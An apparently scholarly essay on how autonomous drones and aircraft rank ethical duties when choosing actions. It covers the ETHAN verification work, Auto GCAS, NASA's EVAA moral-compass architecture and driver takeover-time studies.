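This argument is persuasive for ambiguous cases. The white van is hard because the evidence is weak, but everyone knows the possible harms, and people can decide in advance how much risk of each to accept. The argument is less persuasive for new kinds of cases. Santoro objects to relying on an operator who has no more information than the system, but a drone supervisor may have more, such as a phone call from someone in the building. Even a person who doesn't know what to do can notice when the rule makes no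 sense.

Nyholm also reports a different defence by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who compares imaginary crashes to the ideal gas law, which is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly. The imaginary crashes are meant to help us work out which considerations matter more than others, and a ranking based on them need not predict any actual crash. Hölzer's own recommendation is a rule for handling uncertainty, under which a car should brake unless it can predict well enough what would happen if it swerved.

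How far these replies succeed depends on what was unforeseen. Sometimes it is only a new combination of familiar harms. Suppose that, in the version of the drone example where the river scored 1 and the roof 1.5, there is a rowing race on the river that nobody foresaw, and the software estimates a 2% chance of killing a rower. If a death scores 100, this risk adds 2 to the river's score, making it 3, so the drone goes to the roof. The rule can handle the unforeseen race because the designers had already decided how bad a death is. They had to express this as a number, because merely ranking death above injury would not settle whether a small chance of death is worse than a certain injury. Some philosophers doubt that such harms can be compared at all.

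In other cases the harm itself is missing from the ordering. Suppose the drone is carrying a dangerous virus to a laboratory, and the river supplies the town's drinking water. The designers listed death and injury from impact, and the loss of the cargo, but not contamination. The formula adds nothing for contamination, so the river still scores 1 and the drone heads for it. A supervisor who knew what was in the box could see the mistake at once, and Santoro's reply fails in this case.

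Baum and colleagues would include in the rules the conditions for calling a person, for example when the software is very uncertain or the situation is unlike any it has encountered. That would help with a strange object on the roof. It probably would not help with the virus, since the river looks the same as it did yesterday and the software has no reason to be uncertain. Limits on use offer better protection. If the hospital approved the ordering for blood only, as Devitt's list of authorised missions would require, the drone is not authorised to carry the virus until somebody has considered what could go wrong.

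Some omissions will remain even after that, and people will discover them only after an accident or a near miss. A mistake in a rule is worse than a supervisor's mistake in one respect, because every drone in the fleet will repeat it until someone corrects the rule. But the correction also reaches every drone. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced a fleetwide update that would let its cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively".

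## How a ranking of duties is programmed and checked

Once a hospital and a drone operator have agreed that sparing people matters more than delivering blood, somebody has to write a program that follows this ranking, and somebody has to check that it does. ETHAN, a programming language for the software that controls an uncrewed aircraft, is an attempt to make both possible. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster presented the prototype in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) and developed it in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016).

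### When the ordinary plans run out

ETHAN reasons about ethics only in unusual situations. In normal flight the aircraft follows plans that programmers wrote in advance and checked against the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots. ETHAN's designers assume that these plans are ethical. The ethical reasoning starts when the aircraft has no plan for its situation, or has tried its plan and failed:

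1. The agent, the program that makes the high-level decisions, sends a separate route planner its goal and a list of the ethical principles that apply in the current phase of flight.
2. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the principles it risks violating.
3. The agent sets aside plans it has already tried and compares the labels on the others.
4. It carries out the least unethical plan. If that fails, it moves on to the next.

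The planner never receives the ranking of the principles, which the designers wanted to keep private.

In one test case, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then produces three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing risks both that and a collision on the ground, and breaks a rule about staying above 500 feet. The agent turns left and, when the other aircraft matches that turn too, heads back to base.

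The labels are concrete and depend on the phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air, so designers have to work out which outcomes would violate "do not harm people" in each phase. The labels are also all-or-nothing, since the agent considers whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly. Dennis and colleagues wrote fixed replies for each test case rather than building a general planner that could produce such labels.

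### Which way the order runs

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, repeat the formal definitions from the 2016 article. They write an ethical principle as Eφ, where φ is a statement such as "nobody is hurt". Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause φ to be false or to allow it to become false. An ethical policy is then a pair:

Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩

𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on that set. For any two principles, the policy ranks one as worse to violate or ranks both as equally bad to violate.

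It is easy to read the order sign backwards. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is *less* unethical than violating φ₂, or equally unethical. The example policy for an emergency landing is:

property > the aircraft itself > animals > people

The duty not to harm people comes last in the ranking because harming them is worst. The definition also includes a dummy principle that no plan can violate and ranks it above all the others. This makes sense only if "greater" means "less serious to violate".

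The 2013 paper uses the sign in the same direction, but it also gives each principle a rank number, with higher numbers for graver violations. One of its program listings reverses this numbering. The listing covers a case in which an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The aircraft can turn left, which may damage it and the runway lights; turn right, which may damage it and hit a member of staff; or continue towards a manned aircraft crossing ahead. In the text, the ranks run from 1 for damage to the aircraft itself to 4 for hitting the manned aircraft, and the agent turns left. In the listing, hitting the manned aircraft has rank 1 and damage to the aircraft itself has rank 4. An agent that applied the paper's comparison rule to those numbers would continue towards the manned aircraft.

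The agent did turn left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed listing. But a programmer who copied that listing could build an aircraft that follows its policy perfectly and makes the worst available choice.

### Plans that break several principles

Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of principles that two plans violate, with higher ranks for graver violations. According to Dennis and colleagues, plan 1 is more ethical than plan 2 if either of these conditions holds:

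1. S₂ contains a principle with a higher rank than every principle in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer principles than S₂, and at every rank above i the two sets match one for one.

If neither plan is better by these conditions, they are equally ethical. (The printed version of the first condition compares S₂ with itself, which must be a mistake.) The agent can start at the gravest rank and work down to the first rank where the plans violate different numbers of principles. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is better.

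In another test case, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. Landing in a field with people in it violates principles of ranks 5 and 2, landing in a field under power lines violates principles of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and landing on an empty public road violates principles of ranks 4 and 2. The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one that violates a principle of rank 5. The other two both violate principles of rank 4, but only the field under power lines violates one of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

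*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides by Dennis (2023), gives a simpler version of the rule. It compares the worst violation unique to each plan and, if those are equally bad, the number of principles each plan violates. If this means the total number, the two versions can disagree. Suppose one plan violates a principle of rank 4 and three of rank 1, while another violates a different principle of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Under the 2013 rule, the first plan is better because it violates nothing at rank 3. By total count, the second is better because it violates two principles rather than four. Both versions seem reasonable, so a programmer needs to know how to compare plans as well as how the principles are ranked.

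Suppose the blood drone's designers rank three principles: do not endanger people (3), do not lose the blood (2) and do not damage property (1). The roof is solid concrete and the drone is light, so the planner predicts no damage to the building.

| Landing place | People (3) | Blood (2) | Property (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | violated | – | violated |
| Roof | violated | – | – |
| River | – | violated | – |

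The drone heads for the river because it is the only place where the worst violation is below rank 3. If the river is out of reach, the road and the roof tie at ranks 3 and 2, and the drone heads for the roof because landing there avoids the cars.

With the severity scores from the first example, Goodall's formula sent the drone to the roof even though it could reach the river. Under the ranking, the roof is never better than the river, however small the risk to the tenants.

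The result also depends on how the planner defines "people". If the definition includes the patient who needs the blood, landing in the river violates the principles of ranks 3 and 2, and the roof of an occupied building becomes the best choice under the same ranking.

### A remote risk against a certain loss

Now suppose the drone can reach only two places. One is a large meadow, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a walker. The other is a locked enclosure behind the hospital, where it will hit nobody but will certainly destroy a mobile scanner. Only the meadow poses a risk to people, so under the ranking the drone goes to the enclosure and destroys the scanner. Hardly anyone would want this. The hospital accepts greater risks to pedestrians whenever it sends out an ambulance.

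The planner could ignore risks below a threshold, say 1 in 100,000. The drone would then land in the meadow, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and small differences around it would matter far too much. A risk of 1 in 90,000 would count as much as a certain death, while a risk of 1 in 110,000 would not count at all. Above the threshold, the labels would still not distinguish a 10% chance of killing someone on the road from a 5% chance of injuring someone under the roof.

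The severity of harm poses a similar problem. For the robot that keeps people out of a hole, Dennis and colleagues rank every outcome for humans above every outcome for the robot. They concede that this ranking cannot express an exception, such as letting the robot move too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. Designers could solve this by ranking narrower principles, with "do not kill a person" first, "do not destroy the robot" second and "do not crowd a person" third. This ranking would account for how severe a harm is, but not how probable it is.

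A weighted sum of expected harms takes account of both. Let p be the probability of a death in the meadow, D the severity of a death and L the severity of losing the scanner. The meadow has the lower expected harm if

p × D < L, or equivalently D / L < 1 / p

If p is one in a million, the drone lands in the meadow unless the designers consider a death more than a million times as bad as losing a scanner. The ratio D / L is the number of lost scanners they consider as bad as one death. A strict ranking behaves as if this number were infinite.

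The disadvantage is that designers must supply such rates. The hospital's staff may all agree that a death is worse than losing a scanner, but disagree about whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 times worse. This disagreement changes the choice of landing only when the risk of a death is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. There is a separate dispute about whether a common scale for such different harms exists.

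A weighted sum can also reproduce a ranking if each weight is greater than the sum of all the lower ones. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the drone's three principles, the river scores 2, the roof 4 and the road 5, which is the same order as before. The original robot in the hole experiment used a weighted sum, and Dennis and colleagues note that its builders chose the weights so that it would behave like a strict order. This works only if each violation counts fully or not at all. If the software multiplies the weights by probabilities, a small enough risk to a person will count for less than a loss of property that is certain.

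Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, favour explicit rules anyway because they think that multi-objective optimisation, which searches for the best balance between several goals, makes a system harder to understand and verify. An investigator who asks why an ETHAN aircraft landed on a road can get the answer that every other plan endangered people. With a scoring system, the answer might be "1.5 is less than 5", and the investigator would then have to ask where the severity scores came from. This is an advantage of explicit rules, but I would not call it decisive when the sum has only a few terms, since an investigator can inspect those too.

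The same paper leaves open how far the labels should also record severity and uncertainty. In later work, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues argue that machines should consider uncertainty and whole sequences of actions when making ethical decisions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which are mathematical models of how a system moves between states, to check ethical decisions based on risk.

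### What model checking proves

Testers run a program on a selection of cases, whereas a model checker works through every possible execution of a system, looking for one in which a stated property fails. This requires the system to have a limited number of possible states. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker that runs the agent's actual program, so their results do not depend on a simplified copy of it, although the aircraft's surroundings were still simulated.

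For the case of the oncoming aircraft, they let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. They then checked one property for each of the four principles. The property for φ₃, "do not collide with objects on the ground", was:

□( B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄) )

The square means "always", B means that the agent has stored something as a belief, and φ₄ is "do not collide with aircraft". So whenever the agent's chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, every other untried plan risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

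Together, the four properties show that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other untried plan it knows of violates a principle at least as grave. If only one plan is left, this condition is trivially met, however bad the plan is. How well the method would work on much larger problems remained an open question.

Dennis describes two other ways of varying the cases. One uses unnamed plans with every combination of violations, and the other uses fixed plans but varies which are available. In the second, an aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field under power lines or in a field with people. The model checker went through the combinations and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available.

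Dennis and colleagues did something similar for the robot near the hole. They gave it four possible actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. The robot never chose an action that would leave a human in the hole unless every other action would do so too.

However, they could not prove that the humans would stay out of the hole. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the robot first moved to a far corner, because that was the safe square closest to its goal and nobody yet seemed to be in danger. The second human then approached the hole from the side opposite the robot. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%.

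The robot had made the least bad choice at every step. Its software looked only one action ahead, so it could not account for the first move leaving it without a good second one. A drone could fail in the same way if it kept looking for a better landing place until it could no longer reach the river. The proof would still hold if every later choice was the best one left.

### What the proof takes for granted

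Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they are building the product right, from validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. Luckcuck (2021) uses this distinction in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* and warns of a "reality gap" between designers' models and the world in which the system operates.

The proofs about ETHAN are a form of verification that takes the planner's labels, the sensors' readings and the ranking itself as given. If the drone's camera misses a swimmer, the planner will label a river landing only with the loss of the blood, and the drone will land there. This is consistent with the proof, because no plan available to the agent ranked better under the labels it was given.

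Dennis and Fisher doubt that the people who set a ranking can find its mistakes by reading it before they sign it. Their doubt comes from a smart home they helped to program, which was supposed to evacuate its occupants if there was a fire. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use energy. At night, people needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good effect, and the home did not evacuate them.

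Every line of that model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. Its designers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher are now inclined to treat energy use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, rather than as a means to the evacuation.

They recommend two kinds of check. The first tests whether the program follows its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least bad option according to that theory. The second tests whether the rules produce the right action in particular scenarios, such as a fire at night. The runway listing with the reversed ranks shows why designers need both. A program using those ranks would pass the first check because it would follow its policy exactly, but it would fail the second when tested on the case with the manned aircraft.

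Scenario checks depend on people agreeing about the right answer. Everyone agrees that a house should be evacuated in a fire, but they may not agree about the roof and the river. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* mentions a proposal to compare a machine's choice with an ethicist's in the same dilemma. This would help where ethicists agree, but they are least likely to agree about dilemmas.

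### Priorities that an institution can change

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, published a more general version of this approach in October 2026. They mainly want explicit ethical properties to play a part in training AI models, but their demonstration program also selects actions. An institution enters its principles in a table and gives each a priority. For each priority level Π, the program counts the principles that an action a violates:

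V_Π(a) = number of principles at priority Π that a violates

The program compares two actions from the highest priority down and selects the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. This is essentially ETHAN's rule. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program selects lying. This requires no written exception to the rule against lying, and the program still records the lie as a violation.

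Drechsler and Plump also let an institution mark a principle as a hard rule. The program then rejects any action that breaks it as long as another action breaks no hard rule. If the hospital made "do not endanger people" a hard rule, the drone would still destroy the scanner to avoid the one-in-a-million risk. The priorities do not solve this either, because they only rank the principles, so a priority of 100 does not mean twice as important as a priority of 50.

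Drechsler and Plump's sample principle on protecting life covers only "substantial danger", which might exclude the meadow. But the software that supplies the labels would then need a way to classify dangers as substantial, so its designers would still have to choose a threshold. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid, and that thresholds and some way of handling uncertainty may be necessary. They also accept that a correct program can make the wrong choice if it mispredicts the consequences.

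Drechsler and Plump's most useful addition for a system that can alert a person is their treatment of ties. If two actions violate equally many principles at every level, the program reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. Another part of the system can then ask a person or choose on non-ethical grounds. They argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty.

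A tie of this kind differs from a hard choice in Ruth Chang's sense. If the planner labels both the road and the roof only with "do not endanger people", the program will report a tie and alert the supervisor, even when the choice is easy because one option carries a 10% chance of killing someone and the other a 5% chance of injuring someone. Options that are on a par tend to differ in kind and so to violate different principles, and the program would rank those without alerting anyone.

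## Building the ordering into components

ETHAN keeps its ranking in one program, which compares whole plans. Engineers can also build an ordering from separate components, each of which detects one hazard, and a switch that determines which component steers. American fighter aircraft have carried a simple system of this kind since 2014, and NASA later developed one that must choose between hazards.

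### Taking control from the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The pilot could not respond when an automatic voice in the cockpit said "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", or when an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times. At about the time of the third radio call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

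Auto GCAS works in four steps:

1. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this escape path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. When the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, it takes control, locks the pilot out and flies the recovery.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

A fighter needs only one escape manoeuvre, a wings-level climb, because its engine is powerful. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains that slower aircraft climb less well but turn more tightly. The software for slower aircraft therefore chooses between at least three manoeuvres: a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

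The software has to predict the escape as well as the crash, because an aircraft can be doomed before it hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. If a car is at distance d from the wall, travels at speed v and can slow down at a rate a, it is safe only if

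d ≥ v² / 2a

A car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. A monitor that takes over 40 m from an obstacle, plus a margin for error, leaves the driver in control for as long as possible. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) similarly gives a pilot nearly all the available time to decide and acts just before that time runs out.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

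The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. If the software cannot verify the readings from the orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. If a collision is not clearly imminent, it does not override the pilot.

The safety system puts preventing crashes last because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it can't prevent any crashes once it is off. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that operators often ignored or disabled the ones that gave too many needless warnings. Even a good warning can't help a pilot who is unconscious, and may not help one who is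 disoriented or distracted.

A system that acted before the last moment would presumably save a few more people, but it would also interrupt more harmless low flying. The designers settled this tradeoff in advance, without giving a death or an interrupted mission a severity score. They built their ordering into the system as a threshold for taking control and a set of conditions for switching off.

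Auto GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by May 2021, according to Guy Norris in Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass*. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing it too.

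This is strong evidence that a machine can usefully take control from a person at the last moment, but weaker evidence about moral dilemmas, because pulling up normally harms nobody and causes only a brief interruption. Switching off when in doubt is also acceptable mainly because a pilot can usually keep flying, but an uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact with its operator has no pilot to do so.

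Auto GCAS can take over when it should not, even with a pilot on board. LeClair and colleagues, who studied how to certify it for light civil aircraft, therefore require a way for the pilot to disconnect it immediately.

### A simple guard for a complex system

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, a design in which simple, tested monitors can take control from a complex system that nobody can fully verify. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out the usual parts. ASTM is an international standards body, and it first published the standard in 2017. The parts are:

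- a complex function, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning;
- an input manager, which checks the data from the sensors;
- a safety monitor, which detects when the aircraft is approaching a limit;
- one or more recovery functions, which can bring it back;
- a switch, which connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the controls.

Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, explain that run-time assurance is attractive because the complex function need not meet the strictest certification standard, even if a failure could kill someone. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet it instead. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can then update the complex function without repeating the safety proof. However, the proof depends on a model of the aircraft and no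 longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently. Under F3269, designers also should not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

A person can have either role in this arrangement. In the F-16, the pilot takes the place of the complex function, and the software guards against the pilot's failure. Hook and colleagues consider the reverse for cheap autopilots in light aircraft, where the monitor would disconnect the autopilot and the pilot would be the recovery function. They warn that designers must make sure the pilot can recover the aircraft at that point, or provide another means of recovery, such as a parachute.

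F3269 assumes a single run-time assurance system. It allows several on one aircraft if they do not compete to control the same output. But a system that avoids the ground and a system that avoids other aircraft both have to steer, sometimes in opposite directions.

### The moral compass

NASA addressed this conflict in its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which Mark Skoog led at the agency's Armstrong Flight Research Center. In his 2016 slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog imagined an emergency call launching an uncrewed aircraft that would plan its own flight and carry medical supplies to someone injured in the wilderness. It would have to handle several hazards at once, possibly without a radio link to a pilot.

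EVAA has separate monitors for terrain, air traffic and the limits of permitted airspace, among other things. When the aircraft gets too close to any of these, that monitor requests a manoeuvre and calculates a number for how bad the consequence would be if it didn't get control. All the monitors base this number on the same "rules of behavior", which define how bad different outcomes are. A central function called the "moral compass" compares the numbers and gives control to the monitor with the highest one. When the danger has passed, control returns to whatever was flying the aircraft before.

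NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes the agency's order of priorities, with human safety first, preventing property damage second, and completing the mission third. In some circumstances, EVAA may let an uncrewed aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid one with a pilot.

Suppose the blood drone has full power this time and is flying through a valley. An empty hillside rises ahead and to the right, and a light aircraft with one person on board approaches from the left. The terrain monitor requests a left turn and the traffic monitor requests a right turn. NASA's architecture does not specify a formula for the consequence, so suppose each monitor multiplies probability by severity, as Goodall's formula does. The invented severities are 100 for a death, 5 for losing the blood and 3 for losing the drone.

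| Monitor | Request | Predicted result if refused control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Turn left | Certain crash on the empty hillside | 1 × (5 + 3) = 8 |
| Traffic | Turn right | 20% chance of a collision that kills the pilot and destroys the drone and the blood | 0.2 × (100 + 5 + 3) = 21.6 |

The moral compass gives control to the traffic monitor, and the drone turns right and crashes into the hillside. If the chance of a collision is only 5%, the traffic monitor's consequence falls to 5.4. The terrain monitor then has the higher number, so the drone turns left, putting the pilot of the light aircraft at risk. The result changes at a collision chance of about 7.4% (8 divided by 108).

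Someone who thinks a drone should never endanger a pilot to save itself can replace the rules without changing the monitors or the switch. If a death has a severity of 1,000,000, a 5% chance of a collision has a consequence of about 50,000, and the traffic monitor gets control.

### Why the designers split the monitors

A designer could instead write one large monitor that considers every hazard together and selects the best manoeuvre overall. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of slides by Hook and Skoog, calls this the "mother of all" monitor and argues against it, mainly because several simple systems are more robust than one complex system and easier for engineers to check. Skoog told Aviation Week that a single monitor for all hazards would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to guard. That would defeat the purpose of run-time assurance.

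Skoog also compares the split to the way pilots scan their surroundings, assessing the ground and then the traffic. He thinks a broader view suits mission planning but does not work for urgent reactions.

Splitting the monitors also makes it easier to add new ones. By 2021, NASA was using the same collision-avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and closed airspace. Skoog estimated that his team could add bad weather to the simulator in less than four weeks if given the data.

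The moral compass can stay very simple because the monitors do the difficult calculations. It only finds the largest of a few numbers, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Skoog stresses that the architecture "does not dictate" the weights. A regulator could supply one set of weights for open country and another for a city, where noise and privacy matter more, and the aircraft could switch between them during a flight.

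### What is fixed and what is not

All of this is software, so "hardwired" here means fixed in the design. EVAA's switch is hardwired because the highest consequence always determines what gets control, but the weights are data that somebody can replace. Auto GCAS has no table of weights, so its designers would have to change its thresholds to alter its priorities.

The fixed part of EVAA still has moral content, because whoever chooses the monitors decides part of the ordering before anyone sets a weight. EVAA can take a consequence into account only if it has a monitor for it, so if no component looks for people on the ground, no weight on their lives will protect them. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog presented plans for EVAA's second phase that included monitors for avoiding people and protecting privacy.

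Letting the highest number win is also a moral choice. Suppose the traffic monitor requests a right turn with a consequence of 8. There is a storm and a no-fly zone to the right, so their monitors request a left turn, with consequences of 6 and 5. The moral compass turns the drone right because 8 is the highest number. If the harms add up, the drone incurs a harm of 11 to avoid a harm of 8. New weights could change the result in this case, but with any weights the rule would still go by the largest single harm instead of the total.

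Some dilemmas never reach the moral compass because they arise within a single component. The blood drone's choice between the road, the roof and the river is one example, since EVAA's forced landing system handles all three options. The moral compass can give that system priority, but the ordering used to choose between the roof and the river has to be built into the forced landing system itself.

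A second switch selects a new route when something on the aircraft fails. The collision monitors keep working, so a drone on its way to a forced landing can still avoid a hill or another aircraft.

### What NASA and others tested

Skoog's team began flying an early version on a small uncrewed aircraft in May 2017. The team left the monitors unintegrated to see how they would interact. In one test involving a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between the software that followed the route, the airspace monitor and the ground-collision monitor. The test showed that the switch could resolve a conflict in flight, but it did not involve a conflict in which either option would hurt somebody.

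NASA planned to test the full system on the HQ-90, a drone weighing about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The pandemic prevented the flights, so the team connected the flight hardware to a commercial flight simulator. The project's software lead flew demonstrations from home with a joystick, and EVAA took over when it detected a hazard.

NASA later wrote that in simulation the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. In rural and wilderness areas, the forced landing system did at least as well as a human pilot who could see the aircraft, but the blood drone's emergency happens over a town, where almost every landing place has people nearby. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a paper about the project, also reports that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between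 simultaneous hazards. NASA's summary gives no figures for such conflicts.

After the project ended, NASA made the software available to other agencies. Blackbird Aerospace installed EVAA with its ground-collision module in a light aircraft and flew it for 61.3 hours over 53 flights. LeClair and colleagues report that it rarely intervened unnecessarily and avoided the terrain when the crew recreated real accidents. They also report that the flights revealed "critical deficiencies" in the software. The flights tested only ground avoidance, so they provide little evidence about the moral compass.

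Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is developing a new multi-monitor system with the defence company Shield AI. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three flight tests from that year. In June, the ground-collision software correctly signalled a Cessna's pilot to pull up from simulated terrain. In August, it took control of a remote-control aircraft that Shield AI's autonomy software was steering towards simulated terrain. In November, the team combined the ground-collision software with a monitor that keeps a safe distance from traffic. With another aircraft on its right and terrain in the way, the test aircraft turned left and climbed.

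### Where the design can fail

The moral compass can compare the monitors only if their consequences are on one scale. Skoog's example of a driver who has to choose between hitting a cat and going over a cliff is easy on almost any scale. It is harder to say how many minutes of noise over a school are as bad as a 1% chance of losing the drone. A strict ranking of people over property would avoid many such questions, but that kind of ranking made the blood drone destroy a scanner to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Even with the monitors split, whoever writes the rules of behavior still has to rank the harms.

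A monitor can also report the wrong consequence. Skoog's slides label a collision in the air as "loss of life" and a collision with the ground as "loss of property". That is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, but if there are walkers on the hillside in the valley, the terrain monitor will still report 8 when it should report over 100, and the drone will turn towards them. EVAA's integrity manager looks for faulty or inconsistent data, but the data about the hillside may be consistent and still not include people. A monitor that overstates its consequence is also dangerous, because it will get control when it should not.

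The phrase "not allowed to control" raises another problem, because the risk from a monitor's hazard when that monitor is refused control depends on what the aircraft does instead. Suppose the 5% chance of a collision in the valley assumed that the drone would keep its present course. If the terrain monitor gets control and turns the drone left, towards the light aircraft, the chance might rise to 30%. The traffic monitor's consequence should then have been 32.4, and the moral compass should have given the traffic monitor control.

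The traffic monitor would presumably correct its estimate once the turn began. It would then take control and turn the drone right, towards the hill, which might cause the terrain monitor to take control again. F3269 calls frequent switching between a complex function and its recovery functions "chattering", and tells designers to prevent it. Chattering between two monitors could be worse, because each reversal uses time and space that either manoeuvre needed. Designers could make a monitor keep control for a minimum time, but this would also delay correcting a bad choice.

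The split can also rule out a good manoeuvre. Suppose the drone could climb straight ahead, clearing the hill by a small margin and passing above the light aircraft. The terrain monitor requests a left turn to gain more room above the ground, and the traffic monitor requests a right turn to gain more distance from the aircraft. If the moral compass only selects one of these requests, the drone will never make the climb, although it would harm nobody. The apparent dilemma results from how the designers divided up the work.

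The plans for EVAA's second phase suggest a partial remedy. A diagram in Skoog's slides includes an input for "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which seems to mean that each monitor would also report the manoeuvres that its hazard rules out. The terrain monitor could then rule out turning right and the traffic monitor could rule out turning left, leaving the climb. This would work only for manoeuvres on a list that the monitors share, and the switch could no longer just pick the largest number.

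The November 2025 flight shows that a multi-monitor system can find a manoeuvre that avoids both traffic and terrain. Logan does not explain whether the software searched for a manoeuvre that avoided both, or whether one monitor requested a manoeuvre that happened to avoid the other hazard too. If it was a coincidence, the aircraft could have crashed in a slightly different valley.

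## Whether an alerted person can decide in time

Auto GCAS does not wait for an answer, because its pilot may be unconscious. Most people who receive an alert are awake, but the alert can still fail in three ways. The person may act too late, act in time but choose something they would reject on reflection, or simply accept what the machine proposes. Each failure needs a different remedy, since extra warning time helps a person who is slow but does little for one who would press "accept" anyway.

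### Taking back the wheel

Much of the evidence on how quickly people respond comes from automated cars that ask their drivers to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to first brake, steer or press a button, measured from the alert or, if there was no alert, from the dangerous event.

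The averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of drivers would be too late. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People generally take longer when they are given more time. The average was 3.95 seconds in the least urgent conditions and 2.25 seconds in the most urgent.

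Distraction delays drivers most when it occupies their hands. Drivers holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over than drivers who were not. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers with their eyes closed took about 1.2 seconds longer, though few experiments tested this. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal. Estimates of how much an alert helps vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that it saved 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction in takeover time.

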